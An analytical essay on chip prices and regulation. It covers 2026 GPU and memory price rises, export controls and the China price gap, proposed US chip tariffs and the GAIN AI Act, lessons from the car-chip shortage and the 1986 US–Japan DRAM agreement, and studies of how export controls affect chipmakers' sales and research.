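According to a widely repeated figure, graphics cards became 44% more expensive between July and November 2026. The figure is for consumer cards, which people mostly buy for games. Voltgrid News' *GPU Prices Rose 6% in November* (2026) took it from the website Notebookcheck, which took it from Hardware Unboxed, a video channel that reviews computer parts.

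Tim Schiesser, one of the channel's presenters, also writes the price updates on the website TechSpot. Its *GPU Prices Are Spiraling Out of Control* (2026) reports a 35% rise over the three months to October. Compounding that with the 7% rise in November that Voltgrid News reports for cards other than the RTX 5090 gives 44%, so the two sets of figures very probably come from the same tracker.

Schiesser records the lowest in-stock price for each card in each of ten countries. This method captures real offers, but one shop selling out can change the result. In the United States, the lowest RTX 5050 price rose from $310 to $420 in one month, while in most other countries it rose only a little. The measured change also depends on using July as the starting point. TechSpot (2026) puts the low point in November 2025, and TechRadar's *'Absurd GPU pricing update'* reports a worldwide rise of about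 15% during a three-month period earlier in 2026.

The figure is weak evidence about the price of AI. Data centres mostly use other chips, buy them under contract and need high-bandwidth memory rather than the graphics memory in consumer cards. The two markets are connected because the same companies make both kinds of memory. 蘇 reports that makers of graphics memory are phasing out the older type, and that the newer type is scarce because they give server memory priority on advanced production lines. Some of the increase clearly came from memory. Khan (2026) reports in *NVIDIA RTX 5060 Spikes $75 Overnight In China* that one RTX 5060 card in China went up by $75 to $475 when Nvidia raised the price of the memory it supplies with its processors. The rise in card prices does matter to students and small research groups who run AI models on gaming cards.

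### Demand or regulation?

A rule that reduces supply raises the price and lowers the quantity sold. In 2026, prices and quantities both rose. Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to October about doubled from a year earlier. Some of the increase came from higher prices, but Nvidia was also delivering far more compute. Growing demand, rather than a new limit on supply, explains why both rose.

Export controls on AI chips do not restrict ordinary laptop memory or most gaming cards, yet both became much more expensive. Both rely on the same few memory makers as AI chips, which suggests that limited capacity to make memory is the common cause.

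H100 rental prices also show that compute can get cheaper under strict export controls. After the United States tightened its controls in October 2023, rents fell by about three-quarters from their peak as more chips became available. The controls may have contributed a little to the fall by excluding Chinese buyers.

Tunguz links the rise in B200 rental prices to new AI models. Every major release since September 2025 came just before or during a price jump. The link is plausible because popular models need more chips to run, but developers now release models so often that almost any price jump will fall near a release.

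Regulation could still have contributed to the memory shortage. Controls on chipmaking equipment limit how much capacity Chinese memory makers can add. In August 2025 BIS withdrew a standing permission that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their memory fabs in China without individual licences. It later gave them annual approvals for 2026, which avoided an immediate disruption but left both companies less sure that they could upgrade those fabs. Nobody has published a good estimate of how much these rules have reduced the memory supply.

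Rules that exclude Chinese buyers push prices down. Voltgrid News cites a TrendForce release of 25 November that links a weaker outlook for memory prices to cuts in demand from Chinese cloud companies. Export controls may not have caused those cuts, but the release suggests that lower Chinese demand holds down prices for everyone else.

It is too early to tell whether the November 2026 rule on remote access has affected prices. In the week to 28 November, the rental price of a B200 chip rose by 4.7% while that of the similar B300 fell by 5.7%, so no common effect was visible.

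### The price gap between China and elsewhere

Comparing a chip's price inside and outside China should show how much more a ban makes the excluded buyers pay. Banned chips reach China through smugglers, so the evidence comes from journalists who asked dealers for quotes. In June 2023, Reuters found that dealers in Shenzhen wanted about $20,000 for an Nvidia A100, twice the usual price. In July 2025, the Financial Times reported that a server with eight B200s cost 3 million to 3.5 million yuan (up to about $489,000) in China, roughly 50% more than in the United States. But in September 2024, the newspaper had found that small Chinese cloud companies were charging less than American ones to rent servers with A100s.

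| Product | Date | Price in China | Price in China compared with elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| One A100, purchase | June 2023 | about $20,000 | about 100% higher |
| Server with eight B200s, purchase | July 2025 | 3–3.5 million yuan | about 50% higher |
| Server with eight A100s, hourly rent | September 2024 | about $6 | about 40% lower than the US price of $10 |

The premium on a smuggled chip reflects the smuggler's costs and risk as well as scarcity, and the buyer usually gets no warranty or support from Nvidia. The premium can also change quickly. The B200 servers had cost more than 4 million yuan in May 2025, before more of them arrived.

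The ban seems to have raised the price of new chips much more than the price of basic compute. Rents for A100s were low despite these premiums, but the A100 was already an old chip by 2024. Chinese companies had bought many of them before the ban, smugglers had brought in more, and some Chinese data centres had trouble finding customers. Price gaps also don't measure the biggest problem for some developers, who need tens of thousands of the newest chips and may not be able to buy that many at any price.

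Chinese companies can now also buy the H200 legally, under licence. If they bear the full 25% US tariff, it adds about a quarter to what they pay for the chip. Gaming cards are a poor guide to the gap because most are legal to export. When a retail version of the RTX 5080 rose from 9,999 to 11,999 yuan in July, TechSpot's *Graphics card prices jump by up to 20% in China* (2026) described shops stockpiling cards, and prices were also rising in other countries.

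### Who pays the US chip tariff?

The tariff in force since January 2026 has barely affected American AI companies, because most domestic uses are exempt. CCIA says the data-centre exemption covers only sites larger than 100 megawatts, so a smaller commercial data centre could have to pay unless another exemption applies. Nvidia and its customers share the cost of the tariff on H200s bound for China, but they have not published how they split it.

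The broader tariff the administration is planning would affect many more buyers because, according to CCIA, it would cover data-centre servers. Evidence from earlier tariffs suggests that American buyers would pay most of it. In *The Impact of the 2018 Tariffs on Prices and Welfare* (2019), Mary Amiti, Stephen Redding and David Weinstein found that foreign exporters hardly lowered their prices when the United States imposed tariffs in 2018, so American importers paid almost the full amount. *Tariff Pass-Through at the Border and at the Store* (Cavallo, Gopinath and colleagues, 2021) confirmed this for importers but found that shops raised their prices by much less, so retailers absorbed part of the cost.

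The effect could differ for AI chips because the United States buys so many of them. Suppose it buys half of the world's AI chips, total output is fixed and the elasticity of demand is −1 everywhere. A 25% US tariff makes American customers buy fewer chips, so sellers have to cut their prices to find other buyers. The American price, including the tariff, rises by 12.5%, while the price elsewhere falls by 10%. Nvidia's market power and waiting list could change these numbers, but the example shows why a shortage protects American buyers less than it would if every country charged the same tariff.

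CCIA calculates that a 25% tariff on chips and servers would act as a 15.6% tax on building a data centre. This implies that the taxed equipment makes up about 62% of the cost and that buyers pay the entire tariff. If buyers paid half, as in the example above, the effective tax would be 7.8%.

CCIA's estimate of $180 billion a year is the annual share of the $900 billion in planned investment between 2027 and 2031 that it considers at risk, not the amount companies would pay in tariffs. Some of those projects would go ahead at a higher cost. CCIA represents Amazon, Google and Meta, which would pay much of the tariff. It doubled its estimate between June and October 2026, mainly because planned spending had grown.

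### Do exports leave American buyers short?

In 2025 some members of Congress proposed that chipmakers serve American customers before foreign ones. The GAIN AI Act, an amendment to the annual defence bill, called for the government to deny export licences for the most powerful AI chips and to restrict exports of advanced chips while American customers were waiting for them. Congress left it out of the final bill that December.

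Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that while supply is limited, "every advanced chip sold abroad is a chip the U.S. cannot use". Nvidia said the Gain AI Act addressed a problem that did not exist. "We never deprive American customers in order to serve the rest of the world," a spokesperson said in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much*. The company also argued that foreign sales expand the market for American businesses.

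Carson's argument is stronger now that Nvidia expects to fall short of its customers' demand, because more chips for one country then mean fewer for another. But some exported chips might not otherwise have gone to an American buyer who could use them. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that his company had chips it could not plug in because it lacked powered data-centre space.

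Nvidia now ships so few AI chips to China that redirecting all of them to American customers would hardly shorten the queue. Sales to Europe, the Gulf and the rest of Asia are much larger, and redirecting those chips would lower prices in the United States but raise them in those regions.

The January 2026 rule on H200-class chips adopted a narrower version of the same idea. Exports must not delay American orders for any of the exporter's advanced chips, not only the model going to China, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. The exporter must also certify that the United States has enough of the product and that foundries will not divert capacity from chips for American users to make chips for China.

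These conditions are hard to verify. The rule allows for "normal lead times", which are long during a shortage, and a supplier may not know which order would have used a particular production slot. The capacity condition refers to foundries but not to memory, which is now one of the tightest constraints. An exporter that used memory for Chinese orders would break the rule only if this delayed an American order. Sales to China have been small, so the rule has not yet been seriously tested.

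### What the car-chip shortage showed

A shortage of cheap chips raised car prices sharply between 2020 and 2022. Carmakers cancelled chip orders when the pandemic began, and chipmakers gave the capacity to makers of laptops and other electronics. When people started buying cars again, the carmakers had to wait behind those customers. A winter storm in Texas and a fire at a Japanese chip factory reduced supply further in early 2021.

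Many of the missing parts were simple. Bloomberg's *Why Shortages of a $1 Chip Sparked Crisis in Global Economy* (2021) described a shortage of display drivers, chips that control screens and cost about a dollar. Carmakers can't finish a car if even one chip is missing. The consulting firm AlixPartners estimated in September 2021 that the shortage would reduce car production by 7.7 million vehicles and carmakers' revenue by $210 billion that year, or about $27,000 per lost vehicle.

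American consumer prices rose by 11.8% for new cars and 37.3% for used cars during 2021. On a $40,000 car, 11.8% is about $4,700. If the price of a chip had risen from $1 to $10 and the carmaker had passed on the cost, the car would have cost only $9 more, so the price of the chip itself accounts for almost none of the rise. The shortage does not account for the whole rise, because government payments and low interest rates had also increased demand.

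Regulation played a part in that shortage. In 2020 the United States barred foundries that use American technology from making chips for Huawei. Huawei built up large stocks before the rule took effect. In 2021 Eric Xu, one of Huawei's chairmen, blamed American sanctions for panic buying across the industry. Huawei had an interest in saying so, and the cancelled orders and the pandemic were probably more important. But buyers had little protection against extra demand because their inventories were low. A US Commerce Department survey found that the typical stock of important chips had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than five days' in 2021.

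A rule that cut off the supply of a cheap but essential material or component could disrupt AI server production in the same way. The damage would depend on how many servers the shortage held up, how long manufacturers took to qualify another supplier and how much stock they had kept.

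## What did the 1986 US–Japan chip agreement do?

In September 1986 the United States and Japan signed an agreement that led to minimum prices for Japanese memory chips. The US price of the main memory chip of the time almost doubled within weeks, fell back, and then rose again during a severe shortage in 1988. This is the best-documented case of government action raising chip prices for the companies that buy them. But the agreement was only one cause of the 1988 rise, and it raised prices by reducing how many chips Japan made and exported. Most of today's rules on AI chips do not reduce production and exports in this way.

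### Why the two governments made a deal

Japanese companies overtook American ones in DRAM in the early 1980s. Douglas Irwin, an economist who had worked for the White House Council of Economic Advisers, describes this shift in *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry* (1996). Between 1978 and 1986, the American share of the world DRAM market fell from 70% to 20%, while Japan's rose from under 30% to 75%.

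Computer sales then dipped in 1985. The price of a 256-kilobit DRAM chip fell from $31 in early 1984 to $3 by mid-1985. Intel, Motorola, AMD and National Semiconductor stopped making DRAM, and Mostek went bankrupt. Texas Instruments and Micron were the only American companies still making DRAM for sale to others.

Micron asked the US government for duties against dumping. Dumping traditionally means charging foreign customers less than customers at home, but American law also covers sales below a calculated cost of production. The Commerce Department opened its own case on 256K and larger DRAMs, and in March 1986 it announced preliminary duties averaging about 40%. Japan settled in July by agreeing to prevent dumping. In a secret letter, it also accepted the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would have slightly over 20% of Japan's chip market within five years.

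### How a price floor became an output cut

Each quarter, the Commerce Department calculated a minimum price for each Japanese company's DRAMs and for its EPROMs, another type of memory chip. It set separate minimums so that companies with low costs could still charge less than their rivals. The economist Kenneth Flamm describes the formula in *Forward Pricing versus Fair Value* (1993) as roughly the average cost of production plus 8% profit.

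The formula was stricter than it looks because chips get cheaper to make as a company gains experience, and the floors lagged behind the falling costs. By the industry's rule of thumb, the cost of a chip falls 28% each time total output doubles. In *Semiconductor Dependency and Strategic Trade Policy* (1993), Flamm explains that the Commerce Department based each quarter's floor on the projected cost for the quarter before. If a company's costs were falling by 10% a quarter, its floor would be 20% above its current cost.

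The price floors also ruled out some ordinary competition. A company may sell its first chips at a loss because it learns from making them how to make later ones cheaply. Flamm simulated the market for one-megabit DRAMs with companies that competed normally, without trying to drive rivals out. In one version, the price was below average cost for about the first third of the chip's life.

A minimum price is hard to enforce on a standard product while factories keep making as much as before. When Japanese companies could not sell chips to Americans at the floor price, traders bought them cheaply in Asia, flew them to Canada or Mexico and smuggled them into the United States by car. Irwin notes that the boot of a car could hold about 25,000 chips, so a price gap of $2 per chip was worth $50,000 a trip.

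Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) therefore set out to reduce supply. It published forecasts that served as production targets, and companies that ignored them risked delays to their export licences. In February 1987 it recommended that companies cut DRAM output by 10%. The Japanese subsidiary of Texas Instruments, an American company, was reportedly one of the least cooperative.

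The US government thought Japan was moving too slowly. In April 1987 President Reagan imposed 100% tariffs on $300 million worth of Japanese computers, televisions and power tools. According to Irwin, some MITI officials were reportedly pleased in secret, since the tariffs gave companies a reason to obey them. MITI also gave companies guidance on how much new capacity to build, and Flamm reports that this continued into 1988. By November 1987 the United States was satisfied that the dumping had stopped, and it lifted the tariffs it had imposed because of dumping.

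### What buyers paid, and who received it

The Commerce Department issued its first price floors in August 1986, using old cost data. By late September the American price of a 256K DRAM had almost doubled. Computer makers were shocked. The Semiconductor Industry Association, the American chipmakers' trade association, helped the department get better data, and prices came down with the next quarter's floors.

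The second rise lasted longer. Irwin reports that the price of a 256K DRAM went from about $2.20 at the end of 1986 to $3.50 at the end of 1988. That is a 59% increase for a product whose price normally fell every year. Flamm reports that spot prices roughly quadrupled in the first months of 1988, so buyers without long-term contracts had to pay much more. In Japan, long-term contract prices hardly changed.

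Chips of all kinds made up 15% of the value of American computer production in 1986. If memory was a third of that, a 59% rise in its price would have added about 3% to the cost of a computer, and a quadrupling would have added 15%. For some computer makers, the shortage of memory was a larger problem than its price.

European buyers faced higher prices too, because the United States insisted that Japan stop dumping chips in other countries. The European Community complained under world trade rules, and in 1988 a panel partly upheld the complaint, ruling against Japan's monitoring of export prices in third countries. A year later the Community agreed its own minimum prices with Japan.

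Irwin cites a rough estimate by Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Ann Elliott that the agreement lost American buyers $1.2 billion. Foreign chipmakers gained $835 million of that (about 70%) and American chipmakers gained $260 million (22%). Hufbauer and Elliott also estimated that the agreement created about 2,300 American chip jobs, so buyers lost over $500,000 for each job created. Another economist, Arthur Denzau, calculated that each job saved in DRAM production eliminated one in computer manufacturing.

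So much of the money went abroad because the two governments chose a price floor and output cuts instead of a tariff. The US government would have collected part of the higher price through a tariff, but under the agreement the Japanese sellers kept all of it as scarcity rent. Market analysts estimated the Japanese sellers' 1988 profits from one-megabit DRAMs alone at $1.2 billion. The two American companies that had stayed in the market also did well. DRAM provided up to 60% of Texas Instruments' profits in 1988, and Micron's sales were six times their 1986 level. Irwin takes those figures from the economist Laura Tyson's *Who's Bashing Whom?* (1992).

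### Where production went

The agreement did not bring back the American companies that had given up DRAM. Other products, especially microprocessors, offered higher profits and less direct competition. In June 1989 several of these companies joined with computer makers to found U.S. Memories, which was to make DRAM in the United States. It collapsed seven months later because it had raised too little money and large buyers such as Apple and Sun Microsystems would not commit to buying its chips.

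Texas Instruments and Micron did expand. According to Flamm's figures, American companies' share of one-megabit DRAM production rose from 6% in 1987 to 21% in 1989. The figures are based on where companies have their headquarters, so they include chips that American companies made abroad.

Some production moved to get around the price floors. In August 1986 Motorola agreed to buy unpackaged DRAMs from Toshiba, assemble them in Malaysia and ship them to the United States. Japanese companies opened new production lines in the United States, because the floors applied only to imports. They probably had other reasons too, since four large Japanese chipmakers had announced plans for American DRAM plants by 1981, partly to calm earlier trade disputes.

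The computer makers' trade association warned in 1986 that its members might have to move production overseas to escape high American chip prices. Irwin reports the warning but doesn't mention any company that acted on it. Even if nobody moved, computer makers in Japan gained an advantage. As Richard Baldwin points out in *The impact of the 1986 US-Japan semiconductor agreement* (1994), the price floor did not apply in Japan, so it raised costs only for their foreign rivals.

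The most lasting change was in South Korea. Neither the price floors nor MITI's guidance applied to Samsung, Goldstar and Hyundai, so they could sell as much as they liked at the higher world price. Irwin concludes that this sped up their entry into the market. Their share of one-megabit DRAM production rose from 2% in 1987 to 15% in 1989.

Korean companies would have grown even without the agreement. They already made 10% of the older 64K DRAMs in 1986, and later entrants usually gain share as each generation of chip ages, so it is fairer to compare generations at the same age. Korean companies made 9% of 256K DRAMs five years after the first ones appeared, and 15% of one-megabit DRAMs at the same age. This increase fits Irwin's view that the agreement helped them, but they could also simply have been getting better at making chips. Sangin Park's *An empirical evaluation of the 1986 Semiconductor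 Trade Arrangement* (2009), a later statistical study, also suggests that the agreement may have helped late entrants gain market share and join the race to develop the next generation.

By the early 1990s Samsung had passed Toshiba as the world's largest DRAM maker. Korea as a whole overtook Japan in 1998, according to the encyclopedia article *1986 U.S.–Japan Semiconductor Agreement*. American complaints shifted to the Korean companies as they grew. In 1992 Micron accused them of dumping, and the Commerce Department announced a preliminary duty of 87% on Samsung's chips. After Samsung supplied its production costs, the department reduced the duty to 0.74%.

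### How much of the 1988 price rise did the agreement cause?

Irwin attributes the rise mainly to a surge in demand from computer makers, together with the output cuts MITI had encouraged. A Tech Monitor article defending the agreement went further, complaining that people had begun to blame the agreement for everything that happened in the chip market.

A rough calculation supports Irwin's emphasis on demand. Flamm estimated the price elasticity of demand for one-megabit DRAMs at −1.5. If 256K chips had the same elasticity, a 10% cut in world supply would have raised their price by about 7%. A 59% price increase with no change in demand would have required supply to fall by half.

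This calculation probably understates the agreement's effect. Computer makers cannot redesign their products in a few months, so demand may have been less elastic during the shortage. The guidance on investment may also have mattered more than the 10% cut. Japanese companies could restart idle production lines quickly when demand recovered, but could not quickly build the factories they had put off in 1987.

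Flamm found that American contract prices for 256K DRAMs were well above the agreement's price floors from late 1987 to late 1989, so the floors were not holding prices up. The Commerce Department never published the floors, but he reconstructed them from cost reports that the companies had to file. If the agreement kept prices high in those two years, it must have done so by reducing output and capacity or by making it easier for Japanese companies to act together.

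EPROMs, which keep their contents when the power is off, were subject to the same system of price floors as DRAMs but had no price spike in 1988. Irwin argues that this was because Intel, AMD, Texas Instruments and other American companies had never stopped making EPROMs, so Japanese companies had much less power over the price. DRAM buyers had few alternatives to Japanese companies, which made 82% of the world's 256K DRAMs in 1986 and 99% of the one-megabit ones. The comparison suggests that limits on one country's producers do much less damage when other producers can fill the gap. However, demand for the two types of chip may have grown at different rates, which could also explain some of the difference.

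### Did Japanese companies collude?

Many American chipmakers blamed the shortage on Japanese companies, which they believed had sold below cost to drive out American rivals and were now raising prices together. Analysts linked to the Semiconductor Industry Association pointed out that Japanese companies had begun coordinating output in 1985, before the agreement. Tyson's book repeats this analysis in a chapter she wrote with David Yoffie, a Harvard professor who had joined Intel's board in 1989.

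Flamm faults Tyson and Yoffie for accepting the analysis uncritically, and he gives a different chronology. Japanese companies cut exports in the summer of 1985 after politicians in Tokyo, worried about American complaints, pressed them to. Most of the American companies that stopped making DRAM did so after those cuts. Japanese companies had also tried to coordinate without government help. In September 1981 NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu announced that they would stop increasing output, but the effort failed when Oki and Mitsubishi soon announced increases.

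Government pressure worked better. In February 1982, as the United States prepared to investigate dumping, MITI urged companies to show restraint. The US price of a 64K DRAM doubled in March. By July, the US Justice Department was investigating Japanese chipmakers for keeping prices too high.

Flamm thinks Japanese companies may have colluded later. Demand weakened in 1989 and the companies had idle factories, yet DRAM prices stayed well above the American floors. Companies with spare capacity would normally cut prices to win customers, but several of the largest producers instead cut output by about 10% that autumn. A participant told Flamm about informal meetings, which no government officials attended, where managers from the main companies had printouts of one another's production and capacity.

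He concludes that the agreement was at least a catalyst. MITI had spent years collecting detailed production data and encouraging companies to hold back, which made cooperation easier even after the ministry stopped giving direct orders. Park's estimates also point to collusion, with Japanese companies charging far more for one-megabit DRAMs than they would have if each had planned its output independently to benefit from experience. But Park also finds that the agreement did not push the price above what it cost, on average, to make one more chip. This finding is hard to reconcile with the large profits analysts reported for 1988.

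### How buyers got the floors removed

American computer makers had complained since 1986, but their main trade association also represented chipmakers, so it could not oppose the agreement effectively. In early 1989, the previous year's price rise led the heads of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem to found the Computer Systems Policy Project, a lobbying group for computer makers only.

The US trade representative, now facing opposite demands from two powerful industries, told them to settle the matter between themselves. In October 1990 the industries proposed dropping the price floors, keeping the 20% target for Japan's market and creating a fast procedure for new dumping complaints. The two governments largely adopted the plan in a new five-year agreement. *The 1991 U.S. Japan Semiconductor Agreement* (Bartl, 2015) dates the agreement to 4 June 1991 and describes a shift from stopping dumping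 to opening Japan's market.

From 1990, the American price of 256K DRAMs was below the price floor, so the floors were again a burden: some Japanese companies could not legally compete for American customers. Even after 1991, Japanese companies had to keep collecting cost data in case the United States opened a new investigation. Flamm suggests that the threat of an investigation may have continued to discourage low prices.

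Foreign companies' share of the Japanese chip market reached 20.2% at the end of 1992. It later passed 29%, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Let the U.S.-Japan Semiconductor Agreement Expire*, which credits cooperation between companies rather than the agreement.

### How far the case applies to AI chips

Because MITI persuaded companies to make fewer DRAMs, the agreement is good evidence about rules that reduce output but weak evidence about rules that only change who may buy chips. The closest parallels today would be an international limit on chip production, or a rule that held back investment in new memory plants just before demand rose.

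A rule of that kind could do more damage now. The 256K DRAM market in 1988 was, by Flamm's measure, about as concentrated as one with 11 equal-sized companies. Today, three companies make nearly all high-bandwidth memory. If a rule restricted one or two of them, few others could expand production to replace the lost supply, and a newcomer would need years to catch up.

The history of the printouts is also relevant to proposals that chipmakers report their production to governments. Regulators could use such reports to enforce a limit or plan for shortages. But if companies could see one another's figures, they could also use the reports to keep output low and prices high.

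In other ways the two markets are very different. DRAMs from different makers were almost interchangeable, so a computer maker could easily switch to a Korean supplier. Switching is harder for a company that has written its software for Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia already has more power over its prices than any single DRAM maker had in 1988.

American chipmakers asked for government action in the 1980s, and the ones still making DRAM earned more because of it. But Bown's *How the United States Marched the Semiconductor Industry into Its Trade War* describes the industry as a "reluctant" participant in the more recent trade war with China. Today's export controls take away some of American chipmakers' customers instead of protecting the chipmakers from foreign sellers.

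## Do export controls cut chipmakers' revenue and research?

Export controls reduce American companies' sales, and suppliers that lose a Chinese customer tend to earn less. The evidence that chipmakers also do less research is much weaker. Chip companies affected by the 2022 controls raised their research spending faster than others did, though the AI boom probably explains why. Nvidia has lost almost all of its AI chip business in China, but its revenue still doubled in the year to October 2026.

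### Did American exports to China fall?

Export controls don't always reduce exports, because a company may redesign its product to stay within the limits or find a Chinese buyer that needs no licence. Studies of customs data suggest that the early controls had little effect on overall trade, but that the later ones noticeably cut chip exports.

Deseatnicov, Fukao and colleagues (2024), in *Technological Decoupling Between the U.S. and China*, used monthly American exports to 231 countries from 2017 to 2021 to test whether controlled products did worse in China than elsewhere. Customs statistics and export rules classify goods differently, so the researchers tried six ways of matching the two, some of which used language models to compare product descriptions. Five showed no clear effect, and the sixth gave weak evidence that exports to China had risen. China's retaliatory tariffs did reduce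 American exports.

The controls of that period may have affected too little trade for the effect to be visible in export data. Deseatnicov and colleagues report that only $1.1 billion of the $153.8 billion in American exports to China in 2022, or 0.7%, was shipped under a licence. Under their broadest matching, about 40% of exports to China count as controlled products. If a rule had stopped $1 billion of sales, exports in a category that large would have fallen by less than 2%.

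The controls of October 2022 were much stricter. Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino (2026), in *Throwing sand in the chips*, a working paper from the European Commission's research service, followed trade in 32 semiconductor products until August 2024. They compared American exports of controlled products to China with exports of the same products to other countries, and with exports of uncontrolled semiconductor products to China. They found that chip exports to China fell by 21–36%, depending on the method, though the evidence for the smaller figure is fairly weak. They estimate that an export tax of roughly 4–7% would have had the same effect.

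American exports of chipmaking equipment did not change measurably. Other countries' equipment exports to China rose by 66%, or about $11.5 billion a year, so foreign equipment makers took most of the growth in a market where American companies had been strong.

US customs data miss most of the trade in AI chips. TSMC makes Nvidia's processors in Taiwan, and those shipped directly to China don't count as American exports. The 26% fall that Bonnet and colleagues found in Taiwan's chip exports to China may include some of Nvidia's lost sales. The January 2026 rule could inflate the US figures, because H200s must now pass through the United States on their way to China.

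### What suppliers lose when BIS lists a customer

Besides controlling products, BIS keeps lists of foreign organisations that American companies may not freely supply. One of these lists, the Entity List, includes Huawei and the Chinese foundry SMIC. An American company needs a licence to sell controlled goods to anyone on it, and BIS usually refuses to grant one.

*Securing Technological Leadership?*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York study by Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024, revised 2025), matched these lists with a database of which companies supply which. Its share-price analysis covers 156 American suppliers with Chinese customers that BIS listed between 2010 and 2022. Most of these suppliers were in electronics and industrial machinery, so the study covers far more than chips.

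In the 20 trading days after a listing, the supplier's shares fell by 2.5% more than movements in the wider market would predict. That is a loss in market value of $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156. Lawfare, a website on law and national security, reports the Federal Reserve research's figure as more than $150 billion. Both totals reflect investors' estimate of all the future profits the suppliers would lose, not an annual cost.

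Crosignani and colleagues compared 126 affected suppliers with companies of similar size in the same industries that also exported to China, from three years before a listing to three years after. Relative to those companies, the affected suppliers' revenue fell by 8.6%, their workforce by 6.6%, and their operating profit by a quarter of its average level. Banks also lent them less and charged them more. Their spending on buildings and equipment did not fall significantly. The study did not include research spending among its main outcomes.

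These estimates describe suppliers that had business to lose. The analysis of accounts leaves out 17 suppliers whose share prices reacted more to a later listing than to the first, often because the first covered only a minor subsidiary. Including them gives similar but less precise results.

Suppliers lost more business than the rules required. They ended 50–75% more relationships with Chinese customers that BIS had not listed, and they formed 60–68% fewer new relationships in China. One likely reason is that a supplier can be liable if its customer passes the goods on to a listed company. The penalties can be large. Scowcroft's *Export Controls Beyond Security* reports that Applied Materials agreed in February 2026 to pay $252 million over unlicensed exports to China.

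The suppliers also did not find enough new customers to replace the ones they lost. Three years after a listing, they had fewer customers in total and no more in the United States than before. Their sales relationships in allied countries had not grown.

A Census Bureau working paper, *CTRL+EXP+DEL* (2026), found a similar spillover after the United States restricted exports to Russia in 2014. Affected companies also exported less of their other products and sold less to other countries, and their average payroll fell.

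How far the New York study's findings apply to AI chips depends on whether chipmakers have other buyers. Most suppliers in the study had to look for new customers, whereas Nvidia already has more orders than it can fill. The study is a better guide to companies that sell older chips or ordinary components, and to what could happen to Nvidia if the chip shortage ended.

### Did chip companies cut research?

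*Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* (2024), published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, examines research spending at the 30 companies in the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index, a stock index of large chip companies. Andreas Schumacher, then a visiting fellow at CSIS, read transcripts of the companies' calls with investors to decide which ones the controls had affected. He then compared the affected and unaffected companies' spending on research and development in the two years before the controls with the two years after.

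| Controls | Research spending, affected companies | Research spending, other companies | Patent filings, affected and other companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei listing, May 2019 | about +30% | about +30% | +21% and +12% |
| AI chip and equipment controls, October 2022 | +68% | +27% | not yet available |

The AI boom could explain why research spending rose faster at the companies affected by the 2022 controls, so the study doesn't show that the controls encouraged research. The controls covered advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them, so the companies they affected were also the ones that gained most from the boom. ChatGPT came out less than two months after the controls. If the boom alone would have raised research spending at these companies by 90%, the controls could have reduced that spending by about 12% and the study would still show a rise of 68% against 27%.

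Schumacher lists the boom as one of four possible explanations. The others are new government subsidies for chipmaking, the companies' continued access to leading customers and suppliers such as TSMC, and market shares and profits large enough to protect research budgets from a fall in sales.

The choice of companies may also make the results look better. The study uses the index's membership in September 2024, so it would miss any company that had shrunk and dropped out before then. With only 30 companies split into groups, one or two that grew very quickly can raise a group's average a lot, even though each company has equal weight.

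The Huawei listing is a somewhat fairer test because the affected companies were not all benefiting from the same boom. Their research grew as fast as other companies' research. This is modest evidence that a chip company does not quickly cut research when it loses a large customer, although demand for electronics rose sharply during the pandemic and may have made up for the lost sales.

However, Bonnet and colleagues cite research that found less innovation among American suppliers of the targeted products. The Lawfare article argues that companies base their research spending largely on the size of the market they can sell to, and that frequent policy changes further weaken their incentive to do research.

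Export controls can reduce research by making some new chip designs unprofitable. Suppose a design would cost $1 billion and bring in $1.1 billion of profit before that cost, 13% of it from China. Without China it would bring in only $957 million, so the company would drop the project. The company's total research spending could still rise strongly that year, and nobody outside it would know that one project was missing. A convincing study would need to compare companies that gained equally from AI but had depended on China to different degrees.

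### What would losing the whole Chinese market cost?

The largest estimates come from a simulation by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), another Washington think tank. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) assumes that American companies can no longer sell any chips to China. They lose $77 billion of sales in the first year, or 24% of their worldwide revenue. Competitors take over all of those sales:

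| Companies based in | Extra sales in the first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $20.6 billion |
| European Union | $15.3 billion |
| Taiwan | $14.1 billion |
| Japan | $12.3 billion |
| Mainland China | $9.1 billion |
| Other countries | $5.3 billion |

The $77 billion is American companies' chip sales to China in 2024. World chip sales were $630.5 billion, China bought 24% of them, and American companies supplied 50.7% of those chips. The model assumes that American companies find no other buyers. If they could sell a third of the lost chips elsewhere at the same price, the loss would be $51 billion.

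The estimates of how much each competitor would gain rest on weaker assumptions. The model assumes that each country's companies gain in proportion to their existing share of the world market for each type of chip, whether or not they have spare capacity. It also assumes that the United States does not use the foreign direct product rule to stop foreign companies from filling the gap, although the government already uses that rule for advanced chips. Applying the rule widely would reduce competitors' gains but leave the American loss unchanged.

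ITIF also assumes that American companies supply half of every type of chip China buys, while acknowledging that the true share varies. This matters most for memory, where the model has American companies losing $20.1 billion in sales to Chinese buyers. That is about four-fifths of what Micron, the largest American memory maker, sold worldwide in its 2024 financial year. South Korea's estimated gain is therefore probably far too high, since $16.1 billion of it comes from memory.

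The model uses fixed ratios to estimate the effects on research and jobs. American chip companies spent 17.7% of their revenue on research in 2024, so the model cuts research spending by 17.7% of the lost sales, or about $14 billion of the $56 billion total. It also cuts jobs in proportion to revenue, for a loss of over 80,000 in the industry. For each of those, it adds 5.7 jobs lost elsewhere in the economy, almost 500,000 in all. The total would be a net loss to the economy only if none of these workers found other jobs.

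ITIF assumes that companies spend a fixed share of revenue on research. It calls this assumption conservative because it expects the share to fall when revenue falls. Nvidia's history suggests the opposite, since the company spent 39% more on research in the financial year to January 2023, when its revenue hardly changed.

The AI boom has also made the model's forecasts outdated. In its scenario without decoupling, the whole American chip industry earns about $396 billion a year by 2029. Nvidia alone now has sales running at $463 billion a year, although that includes networking equipment and complete systems.

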